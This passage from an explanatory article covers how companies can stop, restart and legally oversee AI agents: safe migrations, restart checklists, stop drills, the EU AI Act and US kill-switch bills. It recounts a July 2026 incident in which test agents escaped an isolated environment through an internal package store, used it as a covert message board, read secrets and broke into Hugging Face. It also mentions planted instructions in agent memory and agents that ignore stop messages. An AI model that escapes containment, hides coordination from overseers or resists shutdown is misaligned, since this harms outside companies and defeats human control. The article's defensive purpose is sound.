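Stopping an agent immediately can itself cause damage if the agent is partway through a task. Suppose it is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new database, deleting each original once it has copied it. If the company stops the agent after 6,000 records, those records are only in the new database and almost all the others are only in the old one, so programs that use just one of the databases can't find every supplier. The record in progress may be in both. Restarting the migration from the beginning would fail on the 6,000 originals that no longer exist.

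A safer procedure is to copy everything, compare the two databases, switch the programs to the new one and delete the old one only after several days. If the agent is stopped during the copying, the old database is still complete and the company can discard the partial copy. If there isn't enough storage for two databases, the agent can log each finished record so that a program can later continue the migration or undo it.

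Such precautions slow routine work, but the NCSC advises companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve, according to Information Security Buzz. The purchasing company could, for instance, hold payments to new suppliers for an hour. If it stopped the agent within that hour, it would have no payment to recover, and few suppliers would notice the delay.

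### Preparing a restart

An agent that resumes exactly where it stopped may still have the same fault. Before a restart, the company has to save the evidence, replace the credentials and decide what the agent is allowed to remember.

Operators should save the record first because every later step alters it. Turner says the NCSC wants them to collect the agent's transcripts and traces, access logs, the proxy's activity and network traffic. The NCSC also recommends protecting these logs and, where possible, making them impossible to change. The purchasing company should also save a copy of the agent's memory, its queue and the tool definitions in force at the time. Without them, it may never learn whether an odd order came from drift or from a planted instruction, which need different repairs.

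Next, the company replaces every credential that the agent could have read, including those it never used. It should issue the new ones only after the old process, its sub-agents and all its copies have ended, since a surviving copy could read them. If the agent found a password in a file unrelated to its task, the company should change the password and remove it from the file.

The agent's memory goes into quarantine, where investigators can read it but the agent can't. Some models start to drift when they continue a transcript in which an agent has drifted, and a planted instruction can stay in saved notes long after the tool that delivered it is gone. The restarted agent should begin with an empty memory or only reviewed entries. The purchasing agent may therefore have to work without its useful notes on late suppliers until a reviewer releases them.

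The agent then restarts from a clean checkpoint, a state saved before the fault began. The fault may have begun well before the alarm. If prices began to drift on day 1 and the alarm sounded on day 10, a checkpoint from day 9 already contains most of the drift. Old versions can also be unsafe. Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing its new code. The company should run the restored agent on test orders, with no access to money, before reconnecting the payment service.

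It also has to compare the queue with the payment service's ledger. Some orders in the queue may already have gone through, and an agent with no memory of them would pay again.

### Going back a few steps

A full restart may be unnecessary when the fault is an ordinary mistake within one session. Dubey tested a smaller repair, which involved going back to the last fact-gathering step and naming the failed check. It recovered 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for plain re-running (p = 0.0005).

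The share of all tasks that succeeded rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Recovering 45% of the 48% that failed would add about 22 percentage points, so the repair seems to have spoiled few runs that were already correct. Dubey also cites AgentTether, a system that diagnoses runs after they fail. It repaired 59% of failed banking tasks, but the agents and tasks were different, so comparing 59% with 45% doesn't show which method is better.

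The purchasing agent finishes gathering facts in the fourth step, when it reads the supplier's reply. If a check fails before the payment in the fifth step, the agent can safely go back. After the payment, repeating the fifth step could pay twice. Rollback is also the wrong response to a hijack if the planted instruction entered the context before the checkpoint.

### Returning with small permissions

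A restarted agent should have fewer permissions than before, because nobody knows yet whether the repair worked. Official advice for new agents also suits restarted ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national agencies, recommends never granting agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC had earlier advised deploying agents in stages, starting with tightly bounded pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

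*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes a scale from agents that only make suggestions, through agents that act with a person approving each step, to agents that act alone. After a restart, the purchasing agent could move along the same scale. It would first only propose orders, then place orders of up to €100 with a manager approving each payment, and later regain its normal limits. The NCSC suggests starting autonomous work during office hours, when more people are available to watch. Unlike a circuit breaker in its half-open state, the company should not raise the agent's permissions automatically after one successful payment.

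The number of healthy orders needed at each stage depends on how often the fault appeared before. If it affected 5% of orders, an agent that still had the fault would have about a 5% chance of processing 60 orders without it appearing. At the normal pace, 60 orders take three hours. For a fault that affected 1% of orders, the same confidence requires about 300 orders, or a day and a half. The test orders also have to resemble the ones that went wrong. If the fault appeared only with orders above €500, a week of smaller orders would not trigger it.

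## Human authority, drills and legal duties

Stopping an agent requires both a person with the authority to order it and software that can carry out the order. Five parties could stop the purchasing agent, but each has access to only some of its parts.

### Who can stop an agent

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, here the purchasing department | The agent's sessions, schedule and queue | Other departments' agents; payments on their way |
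| The company's security team | The credentials and network routes of every agent in the company | Suppliers' agents; copies on outside machines |
| The model provider | Access to the model, for one customer or for all | Scripts the agent has started; models that customers run themselves |
| The payment provider | Payments by any of its customers | Emails, deletions and payments through other services |
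| The state | Companies in its jurisdiction, by ordering them to act | Copies abroad or on private machines |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US government used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models about a month before the Hugging Face attack. In 2024 a US think tank proposed going further, with AI chips that run only while they hold a valid authorisation. According to Axios, the think tank wants every country with access to such chips to coordinate. Without such a lock, officials have to find every copy of a model before they can switch it off. An executive at Check Point raises this objection in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, noting that AI also runs on phones and laptops.

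The parties that can stop the most agents usually know the least about any particular one. A model provider may notice strange requests, but it can't tell whether a manager asked for 20 boxes of gloves. The purchasing department can tell at once, but it has a reason to keep the agent running, because a stop delays its orders. IT Brew raises a related problem with agents built into purchased software, which either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the right to shut down. The contract should settle in advance which of them has that right.

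A company can prevent most internal disputes from causing delays by letting more people pause an agent than restart it. Anyone on a list of trained staff may pause a single agent without asking permission. Only a named person, or a deputy on nights and holidays, may restart it or stop the whole fleet. If the security team wants a pause and the purchasing department objects, the agent is paused first and the two teams discuss the objection afterwards.

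### Detection and response in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when nobody has a duty to stop the agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The dates below (times in UTC) come from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

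| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the internal network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that use Artifactory as a message board. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and starts a rebuilt version; cyber tests resume on July 7 |
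| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt version | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Many runs end on July 12, but METR does not know why |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity involving Artifactory | Responders begin to stop the runs at 17:37 |
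| July 20 | Both companies find the same stolen credentials | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still running | Staff report the model family shut down on July 23, and shut down the extra version on July 29 |

The first alert came two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly identified its source, but the staff on call mistakenly saw no need to stop the test. Their findings were also not shared widely enough. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board or its significance.

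On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a host machine in the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first stops. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and 12:03 UTC was about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California. The timing may have slowed the response, but it doesn't explain the advice of June 27. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that serious alerts there now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

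The records were split between the two companies, which also caused delay. Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had used, and OpenAI had the agents that had used them. The companies did not compare their evidence until four days after the public disclosure.

OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning and tool calls, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June 27 alert should have led to a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

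OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which it expanded after the attack, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the scope of its investigation. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the runs. In the September 2026 case, after OpenAI had published the rule, the run continued for hours even though a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

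### Automatic stops and human confirmation

OpenAI's experience supports automating some shutdown decisions. The company is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert, and told Axios that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

People are slow, and they tire of approving things. Ten copies of the purchasing agent make 2,000 payments in a ten-hour day, or one every 18 seconds. If one payment in 400 is bad, a person who has to confirm each one approves 399 for every one they should refuse, and few people would still be reading carefully by the afternoon. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that close supervision can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work without it.

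The case for human confirmation is that a wrongful stop can do harm well beyond the agent. An executive at the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's article that workflows could fail overnight if a model became unavailable, and that a switch with too sensitive a trigger could cause economic damage. Another executive expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Attackers could also exploit an automatic stop. If two suspicious orders were enough to halt all ten copies, an intruder could disrupt the company by planting two such orders.

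Whether software should pause an agent at once or ask a person first depends on how quickly the agent could do damage and how many people depend on what would stop. Suppose an alarm gives an 8% chance of a hijack, and a wrongful half-hour pause costs €400. At its usual pace, the agent places ten €400 orders in half an hour, so waiting that long for a person has an expected cost of €320 (8% of €4,000). Pausing at once has an expected cost of €368 (92% of €400), so asking first is slightly cheaper. If the agent is placing one €400 order a second, the same wait has an expected cost of €57,600, and the software should pause it without asking.

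A person should decide whether to stop a whole fleet or a shared model, but the decision needs a deadline and a default action if nobody decides in time. The company also needs a fallback for the work that the stop interrupts. The companies that ITPro interviewed recommend listing every process that relies on a model and having an alternative ready for the important ones. For example, if a clerk can place six orders an hour, the company needs four clerks to match the purchasing agent's usual pace, and they need access to the supplier catalogue before an emergency.

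### A stop drill

A written stop procedure needs to be tested to show that it works. An article in Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access and is doing nothing. The article argues that no agent should get access to systems before passing the drill, and that agents that work as a team should be tested together.

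For the purchasing company, a drill could run as follows:

1. A manager outside the response team plants a harmless fault. For example, a test page in the catalogue lists a bank account that the company itself owns, and the manager approves that account for the day so that the payments go through.
2. The payment provider and one senior manager know about the drill, so that nobody freezes the company's accounts or calls the police. The responders do not know, because the drill also tests whether they notice the fault and whom they call.
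3. The responders order the stop. An observer records the time of the first alert, the order and every later action.
4. The company restarts the agent by its normal procedure and withdraws its approval of the test account.

The observer should take the figures from the payment service, the email server and the list of running programs, not from the agent's own log. The results in this table are invented:

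| Measure | Result | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the alert to the order | 50 minutes | The first person on call thought that someone else had to decide |
| Time from the order to the last action | 6 minutes | One copy's access token outlived the order |
| Actions after the order | 2 payments, 4 emails | The cost of that token |
| Sub-agents left after one minute | 1 of 12 | The harness had no record of it |
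| Wrongful stops | 3 agents | Another department's agents used the same credentials |
| Time to restore normal service | 4 hours | Only one person could release the queue |

The first measure is easy to leave out because a test of the switch alone skips the time before the shutdown order. On July 19 that stage took OpenAI more than five hours. In the same incident, staff found a leftover version of the model still running six days after they had reported the whole family shut down. That version handled little traffic, and a drill should look for similar low-traffic copies.

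One drill on a weekday morning is weak evidence that a stop mechanism works. Some drills should take place at a weekend, and some should include an agent instructed to ignore stop messages, because the software has to stop that agent too. Even twelve monthly drills without a failure establish with 95% confidence only that the stop fails less than about 22% of the time. Between full drills, frequent automatic tests can check single parts, such as whether a revoked token still works.

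In a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The survey did not measure how well the tested switches work.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

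High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that buys gloves probably falls outside these categories, regardless of how much money it can spend.

The Act assigns different duties to the company that develops the model, the company that builds a system from it (the system provider), and the company that uses the system (the deployer). Gardhouse and colleagues find that most of the detail concerns the system provider, which must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks arise. The deployer is closest to what the agent does, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to implement the provider's oversight measures, so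 a provider could specify a stop button that nobody is trained to use.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations. A voluntary code of practice, signed by 24 developers, explains them and lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code does not cover emergency stops for agents. They also doubt that the information developers must disclose about their models is enough for others to supervise the agents built on them.

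### Bills in the US Congress

American proposals place more responsibility on model developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

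The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

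After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

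Under the bill, unintended behaviour counts as an incident if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. The purchasing agent could waste €24,000 a minute for more than two days without reaching that sum. "Loss of control" also counts, with no minimum harm. It includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which, read literally, covers ordinary goal drift. The definition excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in a structured test and ended on another company's servers.

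The purchasing company would have no duties under this bill, because it does not offer a model to anyone. It could still lose its agent within hours if the government ordered its model provider to shut down.

Two other proposals share the name AI Emergency Button Act. In the Senate, John Kennedy's version would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States, but would leave its use to the companies. Kennedy tried to fast-track it on September 16, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Tom Kean Jr. introduced the other bill in the House on September 24.

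The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, is the proposal most relevant to the daily work of companies that run agents. According to ITPro, it would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents.

| Law or bill | Model developers | Those who run agents | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Information for companies that build on their models | Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension when risks arise | In force; these rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
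| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to stop, incident reports, obedience to shutdown orders | Duties only for large companies that offer the system to others | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | A kill switch in each advanced model they sell | None in Kennedy's description | Fast-track attempt failed in September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards from NIST | Standards from NIST | Introduced in September 2026 |

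None of the American bills had become law by the end of September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### Harm that a stop can't undo

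Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a legal duty to provide a stop button would achieve much for agents. They argue that a kill switch requires someone to foresee the events that should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent is in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, and there may be none if the agent has done something irreversible. They call it naive to assume, as Article 14 does, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is feasible.

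The first objection is weaker for controls that limit damage directly. A spending cap works even if nobody predicted why the agent would overspend, and a person can stop an agent for a reason nobody wrote down in advance. The second objection holds for actions already taken, but stopping the agent prevents further ones. In ITPro's article, the head of Keeper Security accepts that a switch would not address every risk but still values it as a minimum for emergencies.

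A kill switch can greatly reduce losses even if it is unreliable. Suppose a fault makes every order worthless from nine in the morning, and nobody can recover the money. Without a stop, the company loses €80,000 over the day. A stop at eleven limits the loss to €16,000. If the stop works only 70% of the time, the expected loss is €35,200, less than half the loss without one.

That calculation assumes the company knows its switch fails three times in ten. If it believes the switch always works and therefore lets the agent place twice as many orders, the expected loss rises to €70,400, which removes most of the benefit. This is the practical argument for drills, and a reason for lawmakers to ask for test results as well as a stop button.

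The scholars' doubt is justified for some actions. An agent can delete the only copy of a database before anyone responds, so either a person has to approve the deletion beforehand or the system has to keep a backup that the agent cannot access.
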